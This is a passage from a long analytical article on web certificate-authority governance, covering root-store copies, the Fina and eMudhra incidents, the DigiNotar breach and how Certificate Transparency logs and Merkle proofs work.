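| Derivative root store | Average updates behind |
|---|---|
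| Alpine Linux | 0.73 |
| Debian and Ubuntu | 1.96 |
| NodeJS | 2.1 |
| Android | 3.22 |
| Amazon Linux | 4.83 |

Some copies of Mozilla's list were almost two years out of date. Amazon Linux and Android shipped versions that were already several months old on the day of an update. The data end in 2021, so these projects may have improved since.

Even an up-to-date copy of Mozilla's list could be wrong, because most copies could only include a root or leave it out. Mozilla's list can also limit a root to email, or to certificates issued before a certain date. Debian and Ubuntu at one time accepted 19 roots for websites even though Mozilla had never trusted them for that purpose.

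The same limitation caused trouble in 2020, when Mozilla began phasing out twelve roots that had belonged to Symantec, once the largest CA. Mozilla kept accepting the roots' older certificates. Debian and Ubuntu had no way to do this, so they deleted eleven of the roots. Debian restored them after many users complained of broken software. NodeJS, a platform for running JavaScript programs, skipped the update, so it kept two unrelated roots that Mozilla had removed at the same time.

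Some projects also made their own changes. Amazon Linux repeatedly restored sixteen roots with weak 1,024-bit keys between 2016 and 2018, after Mozilla had removed them, for no reason the researchers could find. Android made better choices, such as never including the Venezuelan CA Procert, which Mozilla admitted and later expelled.

Mozilla warns anyone who copies its root list that its decisions depend on what its own software can do, and that it sometimes makes a security change in that software instead of in the list. It does not promise to consider other users' needs. Its decisions still affect the security of many servers and phones whose owners are not its users and for whom it accepts no responsibility.

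### The Fina certificates

In September 2025, a CA that only Microsoft trusted caused the kind of problem these studies had warned about. Fina, a Croatian state-owned financial agency, had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, an IP address belonging to the American network company Cloudflare, which had not requested them.

The address leads to a public service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. An attacker who impersonated it could learn which sites a person was trying to visit and send them to false ones. The attacker would need the private key for one of the certificates, a position on the network to intercept the victim's traffic, and software on the victim's device that trusted Fina. Microsoft's list included Fina's root, so Edge and other Windows programs that used the list were exposed. Chrome, Firefox and Safari were not, because Google, Mozilla and Apple did not trust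 Fina.

Cloudflare counted twelve certificates, issued between February 2024 and August 2025. All were in searchable public logs, the first for about 18 months before the matter became public in early September. Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring should have caught them. It found no sign of misuse, and Fina said it had created the certificates by mistake during internal tests and had destroyed the private keys.

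Microsoft said it had asked Fina to act immediately and was blocking the certificates. This response was narrow because blocking a certificate does not stop the CA from issuing another. Under Microsoft's *Security Incident Response Requirements*, even one mis-issued certificate counts as a security incident, but this rule has little effect if nobody notices the certificate.

Fina had asked to join Mozilla's list by 2021, when Ma and colleagues cited the request. Mozilla's users were safe in 2025 because Mozilla had still not admitted Fina, but Microsoft's users depended on a CA that most people who investigate CAs had little reason to watch.

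### When a root program's owner also runs a CA

Google Trust Services, Google's own CA, needs a place on the list that the Chrome Root Program controls. Google could keep its own CA on the list after a mistake that would get a competitor removed. It could also write rules that its own CA can meet more easily than its competitors can. The second kind of favouritism is hard to prove, because a rule can improve security and help Google at the same time. The requirement to automate certificates, for example, suits a large CA with plenty of engineers. It also suits the non-profit Let's Encrypt, and it lets websites replace a bad certificate quickly.

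Microsoft and Apple have similar conflicts of interest. Both run CAs, and Apple publishes audits of its own CAs. Apple also depends on DigiCert, a CA that it has to judge. In the Bugzilla report *DigiCert*, Hollebeek describes errors in the CCADB entries that DigiCert keeps for Apple's certificates.

One safeguard is that Google's policy holds every CA on Chrome's list to the same audit and public incident-reporting requirements. Under the policy, Google cannot grant anyone an exception to the Baseline Requirements. Competitors also have an incentive to look for mistakes. An employee of Sectigo, one of DigiCert's rivals, spotted the errors in the Apple entries. If Google excused a failure by its own CA that it had punished in another, a rival could compare the two incident reports.

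The other root programs provide a stronger check. A CA whose certificates fail in Firefox or on iPhones is of little use to most websites, so a vendor cannot make its own CA succeed just by trusting it. Microsoft had to submit its CA to Mozilla's review. The user bryand filed the public request, *Add 2 Microsoft Roots to Mozilla's Root Store*, and Mozilla added both roots to Firefox.

These safeguards do much more to stop Google from favouring its own CA than to protect competitors from unfair treatment. If Google refuses a rival CA, the rival's certificates will not work in Chrome, even if Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft approve it. Under the arrangement Sleevi described, any dispute goes to Chrome's own leadership.

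## DigiNotar and eMudhra, two authorities whose signing power was exposed

A root program has the least time to deliberate when an outsider can sign certificates in the name of a CA on its list. In 2011 an intruder gained this ability by breaking into the signing systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. In 2025 the Indian CA eMudhra created private keys so small that anyone could calculate them without a break-in. Within a month of each incident becoming public, DigiNotar was bankrupt and eMudhra had decided to stop selling website certificates.

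### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar sold certificates to Dutch notaries, companies and government bodies. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated the breach of DigiNotar and reconstructed it in *Black Tulip*, its final report of 2012. The intruder took over web servers at the edge of DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and worked inwards to the machines that issued certificates. The first false certificate, issued on 10 July, was valid for Google's sites, including Gmail.

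DigiNotar kept its private keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without releasing the key. This makes a key hard to copy, but a module signs what its server sends it, and the intruder controlled the servers. Fox-IT found that the servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak administrator password gave access to all of them.

Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates in the names of Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and others. The true number may be higher, because the intruder had tampered with the logs and DigiNotar's systems held serial numbers that matched no certificate Fox-IT could find.

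DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it knew of, which did not include the Google certificate, and hired a security firm, but it did not tell the browser vendors or the public.

From 4 August, somebody used that certificate against people in Iran on a large scale. Browsers often checked with a CA's server that a certificate was still valid, so DigiNotar's server recorded the internet address of each browser that checked the false one. Fox-IT found about 300,000 addresses in these records, overwhelmingly in Iran. Whoever intercepted these connections could have read people's mail and collected their passwords.

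On 28 August, an Iranian Chrome user asked on Google's help forum why his browser was warning him about Gmail. Chrome contained a short list of the keys Google used for its own sites, a technique called pinning, so it rejected the certificate even though DigiNotar was a trusted CA. Other browsers had no such list and showed an ordinary secure connection.

Most vendors then moved quickly. Microsoft dropped DigiNotar from the list used by recent versions of Windows on 29 August, and Google and Mozilla released new versions of their browsers about a day later. Apple was slower, updating Macs on 9 September and iPhones only in October.

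### An exemption for the Dutch government

DigiNotar mattered more to the Dutch state than its size suggests. It ran its own roots and also intermediate authorities under the state's root, in a system called PKIoverheid. Many public services used its certificates, including DigiD, the login citizens use to file their taxes. If browsers rejected everything DigiNotar had signed, much of the government's online business would stop.

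The government therefore asked Mozilla to exempt the certificates under the state's root, and Mozilla did. Chrome's first block exempted them too. The exemption protected Dutch services, but the risk extended to users in other countries because DigiNotar's PKIoverheid intermediates could sign for any website. For several days, Firefox users, including those in Tehran, relied on an assurance from a government that badly needed those certificates to work.

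Fox-IT then found signs that the intruder had also reached the servers that handled PKIoverheid certificates, and could not rule out that some of those certificates were false. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 3 September, the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar and was taking over its operations. Google said the same day that it would reject every authority DigiNotar ran. Mozilla ended its exemption with a new version of Firefox on 6 September. Microsoft extended its block to all DigiNotar roots that day, but delayed the update in the Netherlands for a week, again at the government's request. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

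Grindal and colleagues cite DigiNotar as a case in which private actors responded collectively to a serious breach. The browser vendors did respond collectively, but the Dutch government twice persuaded them to make allowances for it, and its own announcement ended the exemption. The vendors had the power to decide, but they relied on the Dutch government for much of their information.

### Why Comodo kept its place

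In March 2011, five months before the DigiNotar scandal, an attacker broke into the account of a reseller that approved requests for Comodo, another CA, and obtained nine false certificates for names belonging to Google, Yahoo, Skype, Microsoft and Mozilla. Comodo noticed within hours, revoked all nine and told the browser vendors. The vendors blocked those certificates but kept Comodo's roots on their trusted lists.

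Mozilla's Johnathan Nightingale gave three reasons for removing DigiNotar completely. First, DigiNotar had failed to notify Mozilla, even though some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Second, nobody knew how many false certificates existed. Third, attackers were using them against real people. Comodo had done much better on the first two points, because it reported its own breach and could list every false certificate.

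Comodo was also one of the largest CAs, which are the hardest to remove. Its candour and its size were both reasons for leniency, and the two cases are not enough to tell how much each mattered. A large CA that had concealed a breach would have been a better test.

### A private key of 4

eMudhra, based in Bengaluru, sold website certificates under the emSign brand. On 30 April 2025 it held a key ceremony for a group of new intermediates. iTnews, an Australian technology site that quotes eMudhra's later incident report, puts the group at 16 keys, while Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) gives 24 intermediates.

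eMudhra generated the keys in hardware modules made by Utimaco and planned to move them to modules made by Crypto4A for a new American facility. For the transfer, its staff wrote a Python script and switched off the Utimaco module's government-approved security mode. One line of the script cut each elliptic-curve private key down to its first byte. The original keys remained intact, but the truncated copies had similar labels, and staff picked the copies when they prepared the certificate requests.

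The keys belonged to a widely used elliptic curve called P-384. The standard for this curve fixes a starting point, G, which everyone knows. A CA chooses a secret whole number *d* and calculates

Q = *d* × G

This means adding *d* copies of G together, using the curve's rule for adding points. *d* is the private key, and the point Q is the public key that appears in the certificate. A computer can calculate Q from *d* almost instantly, but it cannot feasibly recover *d* from Q if *d* is a random number from the full range, which runs to 116 digits. The best general method known would take about 2¹⁹² steps.

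A full-length P-384 private key occupies 48 bytes, but eMudhra's script kept only one of them. A byte can hold any whole number from 0 to 255, and zero is not a valid private key, so only 255 keys were possible. An attacker takes the public key Q from the certificate, calculates multiples of the curve's base point G (G, 2G, 3G and so on), and compares each result with Q. A match must appear within 255 tries, and for the key whose value was 4, it appears on the fourth.

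The security researcher Scott Helme recovered all the keys, among them 4, 56 and 115, in less than a second on his laptop. Eight intermediates had such keys. Six were for website certificates, and all four root programs trusted them. The other two were for signing software, and only Microsoft trusted them. Anyone who worked out one of the six keys could sign a certificate for any website.

### How the flaw passed two audits

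The certificates looked normal. The point 4G has coordinates as long and random-looking as any other public key's, and signatures made with the private key 4 verify correctly against it. A reviewer could check a certificate's format, dates and chain to the root without noticing the flaw. To find it, someone had to suspect that the private key might be tiny and try small numbers.

eMudhra conceded in its incident report, as quoted by iTnews, that "nothing in the ceremony tested CA key strength" or compared the certified key with the one originally generated. The company added that the Baseline Requirements do not require such a check. The intermediates then went through two annual WebTrust audit cycles.

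An auditor's report that emSign published on a root key ceremony indicates what auditors examine. The auditors studied the key generation plan, compared the ceremony's script with standard industry practice, and tested the controls that protected the keys' secrecy and integrity. These checks help protect against a thief or a careless employee, but much less against a programming error in a tool that authorised staff use in the approved room.

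The weeks after the April 2025 ceremony also brought smaller public failures:

- eMudhra disclosed a new issuing certificate, generated on the day of the ceremony, two days after Mozilla's deadline, according to Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2025), a Bugzilla entry.
- On 3 June, Sectigo's staff told eMudhra that the signatures on several of its revocation lists did not verify, and asked whether it had used the wrong private key. Another Bugzilla entry, also titled *eMudhra* (2025), records that more than 48 hours later they had no reply, although eMudhra had 24 hours to respond.
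- eMudhra then confirmed that it had signed the lists of six intermediates with an incorrectly configured key, as Mozilla (2025) records.

The last of these may have been a symptom of the two sets of keys. If a certificate contains the truncated key and the CA signs a revocation list with the original, the list's signature will fail in this way. An unrelated configuration mistake would look the same, so the episode is at most a missed clue.

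The root programs also missed the flaw. A researcher known only as Wayne eventually found it while running a check against the CCADB. The programs' staff could have run the same check at any time since May 2025. A test for tiny keys takes less than a second, and the detailed audit reports that Mozilla will require from 2027 would at least show Mozilla which tests an auditor had performed.

### Four days in October

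Wayne proved that he had the keys by signing one sentence, "We have a problem here – Wayne", with each of them. His report went to the four root programs and to eMudhra. The Czech site Root.cz and The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, give the timing of the response:

- **17 October 2026:** The report reached Mozilla at 20:06 UTC, on a Saturday evening. Firefox blocked the intermediates in under three hours. Google verified the finding and blocked them in Chrome the same night.
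- **18 October:** eMudhra revoked all eight certificates.
- **19 October:** Apple blocked them, and Google sent an equivalent block to Android devices.
- **20 October:** Microsoft blocked them. Mozilla's Dennis Jackson made the incident public.

Firefox could act in hours because of OneCRL, a list of revoked certificates that the browser downloads in the background. Mozilla introduced the list in 2015. At the time of the DigiNotar breach, Mozilla had to build a new version of Firefox, and users were safe only once they had installed it. Chrome has a similar list, CRLSet.

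These lists exist because an attacker can block ordinary revocation checks. A CA can revoke a certificate, but the browser has to query the CA to find out. The CAs' servers were often slow or unavailable, so browsers have generally accepted a certificate when they got no reply. An attacker who can intercept a victim's connection to a bank can also block the query to the CA. The browser can check a list already on the device without contacting the CA.

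Chrome blocked the public keys themselves, which mattered because Sectigo had cross-signed all eight intermediates in May 2025. In cross-signing, a second CA signs a certificate for the same key, so browsers can trace the key to either company's root. Blocking the key closes both routes. Sectigo has since revoked its cross-signatures, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*.

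The decision to block was easy. Anyone could confirm the danger by checking the signed sentence, eMudhra did not dispute it, and the company said none of the eight intermediates had ever issued a certificate to a customer. Mozilla and Google could therefore act without consulting anyone, and no website lost its certificate as a result.

They also kept the matter from the public for three days. This was sensible, because anyone who knew the keys were small could have recovered them within minutes, but it meant that some organisations heard before others. Cloudflare learned of the compromise on the afternoon of 19 October, according to Mint (2026), while most people who maintain servers and applications didn't hear until the next day.

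### From eight intermediates to the whole company

Removing a root takes more judgement, because it can break the websites of customers who have done nothing wrong. On 20 October Mozilla announced that it was removing G3, the root above the weak intermediates. It wanted to protect software that uses its root list but does not receive OneCRL, and several people had by then recovered the keys independently. Google scheduled the same step in Chrome for 27 October (The New Indian Express, *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*, 2026). eMudhra stopped issuing from G3 and estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates would need replacing.

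Mozilla did not at first remove G1, an older eMudhra root. The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* reports that eMudhra's board decided on 22 October to leave the business anyway. The company could afford to, since it put the business at about 1% of its revenue, though its shares had fallen 34% in three days, according to Business Today's *eMudhra shares plunge 14%, take three day fall to 34%; here's why*.

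In November, eMudhra revoked eight more intermediates, which used a different kind of key, RSA. In October, one of its engineers had said that these were unaffected because the script handled them separately. The company later found that their private keys had passed through the ceremony computer's ordinary memory during the transfer. Root.cz's *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů* explains that the keys showed no sign of weakness, but eMudhra could not prove that it had handled them safely throughout. Unlike the first eight, some of these intermediates were being used to issue certificates to customers.

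The four vendors did not treat what was left of eMudhra alike:

| Vendor | Weak-key intermediates blocked | Terms for certificates under the older G1 root |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 17 October | Reject those issued after 16 November; accept older ones until they expire |
| Google | 17 October | Same as Mozilla |
| Apple | 19 October | Reject all from 30 November, whatever their date of issue |
| Microsoft | 20 October | Accounts conflict |

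iTnews reports that Microsoft would remove all ten remaining eMudhra roots from Windows, Edge and Azure from 16 November. Lautier, in *Safari bloque des sites légitimes ?*, writes that Microsoft followed Google and Mozilla and rejected only newer certificates. If Windows had refused the older ones too, customers who were still replacing theirs would have had trouble two weeks before Apple's date. Two late-November warnings, Teknófilo's *Safari podría dejar de abrir algunas webs el 30 de noviembre* (2026) and ETN's *Osa verkkosivuista voi lakata toimimasta Applen laitteilla*, concern only Apple devices. That favours Lautier's version without settling it.

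Lautier, writing on 1 December, treats both the 16 November and the 30 November cut-offs as in force. The evidence for Apple's cut-off is weaker than one would expect, because the date comes from eMudhra and, as Lautier points out, does not appear in Apple's own support note.

Apple's terms were also harsher than its usual practice. Its *Changes to Certification Authorities and certificates* says that certificates issued by the effective date of a removal should keep working until they expire. Lautier defends the exception, arguing that a CA whose keys anyone could guess no longer deserves to be believed. The argument has some force, since eMudhra had already withdrawn one assurance about its other keys. But the exception hurt the owners of the G1 certificates, which nobody had shown to be false.

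That burden fell mainly on American universities. In mid-November, about sixty of them still had more than 8,000 certificates to replace. Stanford and Cornell warned that some of their sites might stop working, and Britain's health service sent hospitals a similar notice. Cornell had obtained its certificates through InCommon, a service for American universities, according to Sada El-Balad's *أجهزة Apple قد توقف دعم مواقع تستخدم شهادات emSign اليوم الإثنين* (2026). A university that gets its certificates this way may never have chosen eMudhra itself.

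In 2011, the Dutch government asked browser vendors for a delay and got one. It had a minister to speak for it, and the country's public services were at stake. The universities had no comparable advocate, though Mozilla and Google gave them more time than Apple did.

### Was anyone attacked?

DigiNotar's certificates had many victims, and Fox-IT could count the addresses they connected from, but no one has identified a victim of eMudhra's weak keys. Google found that none of the six website intermediates had signed any certificate recorded in the public Certificate Transparency logs before the block. Major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging, so an attacker who wanted them to accept a certificate would probably have left a record in the logs.

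The logs can't rule out attacks on other software, much of which accepts unlogged certificates. The keys were recoverable for almost 18 months, compared with the seven weeks between DigiNotar's first false certificate and its exposure. An attacker who found the flaw early could have used it against a program that downloads its own updates, for example, without appearing in any public record. Cloudflare reviewed its own services and found no sign of exploitation, but that is little evidence about anyone else's.

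Vendors acted promptly in both cases once they knew. Most of the improvement since 2011 has been in how vendors learn of a problem and how fast a block reaches users. DigiNotar withheld its discovery for almost six weeks, while in the eMudhra case Wayne told all four root programs at once. Detection was no better, since in both cases an outsider raised the alarm after the CA's own controls had failed.

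### Software that the blocks did not reach

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda warned that cleaning up after eMudhra could be harder than after Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that exposed the memory of a large share of the web's servers. Server owners could fix Heartbleed by updating their servers, but the eMudhra keys endangered every program that trusted the affected roots, including those on old phones and household devices whose makers no longer update them.

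Even on a current Mac, Apple's block of 19 October covered only Safari, Mail and apps built on Apple's own networking code. Command-line tools such as curl and git, which developers use to fetch files and software, rely on a separate list of roots. They kept accepting the certificates until Apple removed five roots from that list in a later system update, as Root.cz's *macOS už nedůvěřuje certifikátům eMudhra ani v příkazové řádce* describes.

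Other projects had to publish their own fixes. Go, a programming language, released versions that reject the eight intermediates, but developers then had to rebuild each application with one of those versions. Oracle issued an emergency update for Java, according to Cybernews' *eMudhra quits issuing trust certificates after blunder triggers Java and Python updates*. Fixes for Node.js and for Composer, a tool for PHP developers, were still in progress when Root.cz listed what was available.

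Even if an administrator deleted eMudhra's root, a program that never checks revocation could still use the cross-signatures to trace the weak intermediates to a Sectigo root. Root.cz therefore gave administrators of several Linux systems commands to disable both eMudhra's G3 root and Comodo AAA Services, a Sectigo root that still has the company's old name. Disabling the Comodo root can also block access to websites with no connection to eMudhra.

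## Certificate Transparency, the public record imposed on certificate authorities

DigiNotar's false certificates stayed hidden for weeks partly because nobody outside the company could see what it had signed. Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue. Google's engineers proposed it after the DigiNotar breach, and Chrome, Safari and desktop Firefox now reject a public CA's certificate if it lacks evidence of logging. False certificates can be logged just as genuine ones can, so CT protects a website only if somebody notices the false entry.

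### From the certificate authority to the log

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the original design while working at Google. A certificate normally enters the record like this:

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the contents of the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA signs it and sends it to several logs.
2. Each log checks that the signatures lead back to a root it accepts. This keeps out spam and ties every entry to a CA.
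3. The log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period.
4. The CA copies the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the website's owner, who doesn't have to change anything on the server.
5. The log adds the new entries to its hash tree and signs a short summary of the whole tree.

A CA cannot dismiss a bad precertificate as a draft, because the design treats signing one as equal to issuing the certificate.

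The timestamps let CAs issue certificates in seconds, without waiting for a log to publish its next tree. If a log published one tree a day and CAs waited for it, a certificate would take 12 hours on average, as the former Mozilla engineer Eric Rescorla points out in *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (Educated Guesswork, 2023).

### A tree of eight certificates

Logs organize certificates in a Merkle tree, which lets anyone check for one certificate without downloading the whole log. They build the tree with SHA-256, a hash function that turns data of any length into a 32-byte value called a hash. In practice, any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash.

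Take a log of eight certificates. It hashes each certificate to get L1 to L8, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that N12 = H(L1, L2). It repeats this until one hash, the root of the tree, is left. (This root has nothing to do with a CA's root certificate.)

```
                     root
              /                \
         N1234                  N5678
        /     \                /     \
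     N12       N34          N56       N78
    /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
   L1  L2    L3  L4       L5  L6    L7  L8
```

Suppose a bank wants proof that its certificate, the third, is in the tree. The log sends it three hashes: L4, N12 and N5678. The bank hashes its own certificate to get L3 and then calculates:

- N34 = H(L3, L4)
- N1234 = H(N12, N34)
- root = H(N1234, N5678)

If the result matches the root that the log signed, the certificate is in the tree. This is called an inclusion proof. It takes 96 bytes, and the bank doesn't need to see the other seven certificates.

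Doubling the number of certificates adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Eight certificates (2³) need three hashes, about a million (2²⁰) need twenty, and about a billion (2³⁰) need thirty, or 960 bytes. The 4.55 billion certificates that TechnologyChecker counted in four weeks of 2026 would need at most 33 hashes.

A second kind of proof, the consistency proof, shows that a log has only added entries. Suppose an observer saved the log's root, N1234, when the log held four certificates. When the log holds eight, it sends the observer N5678. The observer hashes N1234 and N5678 together and compares the result with the new signed root. If the log had deleted or altered the second certificate, the two would not match.

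The proof needs a few more hashes when the number of certificates in the older tree isn't a power of two. If the observer's saved root covered six certificates, the log would send N1234, N56 and N78. The first two reproduce the old root, and all three together produce the new one.

### What the browser checks

Browsers normally check the signatures on the timestamps, using a built-in list of approved logs and their public keys, instead of doing either of these calculations. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires embedded timestamps from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. At least two different operators must run these logs, and at least one of the logs must still be in good standing.

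Chrome stops enforcing CT if its list of logs is more than 70 days old, because it might otherwise reject certificates recorded in logs missing from the list. Google sends out a new list every day, separately from software updates, so a browser loses the protection only if it has received neither a new list nor a software update in more than 70 days.

A timestamp proves only that a log promised to publish the certificate. A dishonest CA with the help of two dishonest logs under different operators could produce a certificate that browsers accept and that never appears in public. Educated Guesswork therefore describes CT in practice as a countersignature scheme with a lot of unnecessary machinery. Dana Keeler of Mozilla, who announced Firefox's enforcement of CT, said she did not fundamentally disagree with the criticism but still considered CT useful.

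Browsers have good reason not to request inclusion proofs, because the request would tell the log which site the user was visiting, and a certificate issued minutes ago might not be in the tree yet. Laurie and colleagues also wanted browsers to compare signed roots with one another, which would expose a log that showed different trees to different people. They left the method to a later document, and browsers never adopted one.

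Chrome takes the more modest step of asking Google, for a small sample of connections, whether Google has seen the certificate's timestamp. The query is designed to conceal which timestamp Chrome is asking about. This check would probably catch an attacker who used an unlogged certificate against 300,000 people, as happened with DigiNotar's Google certificate, but it might miss one who targeted a handful of dissidents. In either case, Chrome would have accepted the certificate before Google could find out.

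### How logging became compulsory

Google published a draft of the protocol, Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* (2012), in September 2012, and a fuller specification followed in June 2013. CAs had little reason to adopt it. Logging by one CA does nothing for its own customers, because an attacker can try to get a false certificate from another CA. Many CAs also feared that logging would slow issuance.

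Grindal and colleagues found tense discussions of CT in the CA/Browser Forum's minutes. In February 2014, Google's Ryan Sleevi told members that CT was not in the interests of some CAs, whose business interests were "not aligned entirely with our security goals for our users". The browser vendors eventually imposed CT through their own policies rather than through the Forum's Baseline Requirements, so the CAs never had a vote on it.

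Google still couldn't reject every unlogged certificate at once without breaking too many websites in Chrome. It began by requiring logging for extended-validation certificates in 2015, according to DigiCert, and asked Symantec to adopt CT that year after Symantec mis-issued a certificate for google.com. In April 2018 it extended the requirement to all website certificates. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* notes that Chrome was the first browser to enforce this, in May. A Google study that Grindal and colleagues cite found that CT covered over 60% of encrypted web traffic and that few sites broke.

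Apple introduced its own rules, which differed from Chrome's for about a year until the two policies matched again in April 2022. That month, Chrome also dropped its requirement that every certificate have a timestamp from one of Google's own logs. In *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, Ristić (2022) attributes the old rule to an early shortage of log operators. Google's sample checks, which began in March 2021, had made it safer to rely on other companies' logs.

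Firefox began enforcing Certificate Transparency on desktop much later, with version 135 in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). Enforcement on Android followed with version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026). In November 2025, however, a user reported in Mozilla's Bugzilla that Firefox 145 on Android still loaded a test site whose certificate had no timestamps. Mozilla had not confirmed the fault at that point.

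A CA can still issue a certificate without timestamps. Google does not count this as mis-issuance, but the certificate fails in Chrome. According to DigiCert, Google's root program also required CAs to record every website certificate in at least one log by 15 June 2026. Previously, a certificate meant only for software that never checks timestamps could stay out of the logs without breaking Chrome's rules.

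Some other programs do check, but their protection is very weak. Some Android apps relied on copies of Google's log list, which changes as logs open and close. Google says the frozen lists available to these apps include two imitation logs whose private keys anyone can obtain, so anyone can forge timestamps that the apps will accept. It planned to break the affected apps briefly from July 2026 to alert developers it had no other way to reach. In *Use only current Google-provided Certificate Transparency Enforcement Libraries* (2026), DigiCert tells developers to switch to the checks built into Android 16 and later.

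### Newer logs

Logs are difficult to run because an operator can't quietly repair a mistake. In August 2023, DigiCert lost a log because a single bit flipped in one entry. That November, an outage at Cloudflare kept thousands of certificates out of its log past the promised deadline, which Chrome capped at 24 hours.

Since April 2025 Chrome has also accepted a newer kind of log, which publishes the tree as static files that an ordinary web server can deliver. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* gives these logs at most one minute to add an entry. Their timestamps include the entry's position in the log, so the log has to assign that position before it replies to the CA. This leaves much less time for an entry to go missing and lets monitors see new certificates sooner, though browsers still rely on the log's promise to add the certificate.

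In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025) asked operators to keep their older logs running while Google tested the new kind. Each new log may accept only certificates that expire within a set range of dates, which stops it from growing forever.

A proposal called Merkle Tree Certificates would go further. Signatures that can withstand a quantum computer are much larger than today's, and a certificate with two timestamps already contains three signatures. Under the proposal, a CA would sign the root of a whole tree of certificates, and each website would present a short proof that its certificate is in the tree, which the browser would check directly. *Where Trust Bottoms Out* (Hardman, 2026) describes the proposal as a draft that nobody has yet deployed at scale.

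### Who watches the logs

A false certificate for a bank can look just like a real one in the log. Often only the bank knows that it never asked for the certificate, so it has to search the logs or pay a monitoring service to do so. If it finds a false entry, it must persuade the CA to revoke the certificate. The attacker can use the certificate as soon as the CA issues it, but an older log may take a day to display the entry.

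Other errors are easier to catch because checking for them requires no knowledge of the certificate's owner. A researcher can write a program that tests every logged certificate for a forbidden field or an excessive lifetime. Grindal and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found that more than 12% of certificates issued in 2012 contained errors or were mis-issued, compared with 0.02% in 2017.

They offer this decline as evidence that industry self-regulation works. It may be, but it is weak evidence for compulsory logging, because almost all the decline came before 2018, when Chrome began requiring every certificate to be logged. Other changes may explain it. The Baseline Requirements took effect in 2012, and issuance shifted to a few large CAs with automated systems. Three issuers with error rates close to zero signed 80% of the certificates in the data. Most importantly, the error rate covers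 mainly routine errors, and one deliberately false certificate for Gmail would not visibly change it.

The evidence on monitoring is weaker. Hardman cites research that found significant gaps in how actively monitors inspect logs and how reliably they detect problems, but he gives no figures, and he is arguing for a rival system. The Fina case is a clear example of such a gap, since Cloudflare missed the logged certificates for its address even though it runs its own logs. Small businesses without security staff are unlikely to do better.

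A log is useful after an incident even if nobody was watching it before. Google, for example, searched the logs for certificates signed with eMudhra's weak keys. Fox-IT had no such public record to search after the DigiNotar breach.

### Evidence the authority cannot withhold

Before CT, a root program learned about a CA mainly from the CA itself and the auditors it had hired. With CT, a CA has to publish its certificates in order to sell them, and competitors, researchers and root programs can examine the same copies. Logs must keep the full chain of signatures behind each entry, so a CA cannot hide its role by submitting an incomplete chain. Log operators may not restrict who reads the data.

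When a root program proposes to remove a CA, the CA can still argue that an error was harmless, but it can hardly deny having issued a logged certificate that carries its signature. The log does not record how the CA checked the applicant or whether the mistake was deliberate, so root programs still depend on incident reports and the CA's candour to answer those questions.

The logs also help vendors remove a CA without breaking every site that uses it. Google can set a cut-off date for a root and accept only certificates with log timestamps from before that date. The CA could write a false issue date into a certificate, but it could not backdate the timestamps without the log operators' help. Google deletes the root once no valid certificates from before the cut-off remain.

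Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a compressed list of all revoked certificates that appear in CT logs, which Firefox uses to decide which certificates to block. Desktop versions from 137 onwards store the list and update it every 12 hours. CRLite suggests that revocation lists are still useful as a remedy for mis-issuance, although Grindal and colleagues argue that CT has made them largely obsolete for that purpose. A log can reveal a bad certificate, but the browser still needs a signal to reject it.

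### Who approves the logs

The original specification called the logs "untrusted", meaning that anyone could verify them. But browsers accept a log's promise without checking it, so somebody has to decide which logs are reliable, and Google decides for Chrome. An applicant registers publicly and declares that it is independent of existing operators. Google then tests whether the applicant's logs stay available and show the same tree to everyone. Google can remove a log "at any time, and for any reason".

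Keeler said in February 2025 that Firefox derived its log list from Google's, so Google's choices also affected a competitor's browser. Removing a log does less damage than removing a CA, because Chrome still counts timestamps the log issued before its retirement if the certificate also has one from a log in good standing.

In December 2023 Chrome accepted logs from only six operators: Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo, Let's Encrypt and TrustAsia. All except Cloudflare also ran CAs, so companies subject to CT kept most of the record. Google ran a CA and its own logs, decided which other logs Chrome would accept, and audited whether their operators kept their promises.

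Google explained in ACM Queue why it had chosen CT, and warned there against fixing one set of trusted third parties by introducing another. Hardman argues that CT did just that, since users now depend on log operators and the vendors who approve them, as well as on CAs. He is right about the dependence, but these new parties cannot create a false certificate by themselves. An attacker who controlled one CA could work in secret before CT, but now also needs help from two log operators to get an unlogged certificate past Chrome.

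Log operators also decide which CAs' roots to accept. A CA whose root no log accepts can't obtain timestamps, so its certificates fail in browsers that enforce CT. Google expects logs to accept the CAs that Chrome trusts, but this didn't protect a CA that only Mozilla had admitted. In October 2025, Mozilla's Ben Wilson proposed requiring approved logs to accept every website root on Mozilla's list when the log starts or joins (Wilson's *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (2025)).

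### Private names in a public record

CT also publishes information that some website owners would prefer to keep private. When a company gets a certificate for an internal machine or an unreleased product, its name appears in the public logs. A competitor might learn of a planned merger this way, and an attacker might find a poorly secured test server.

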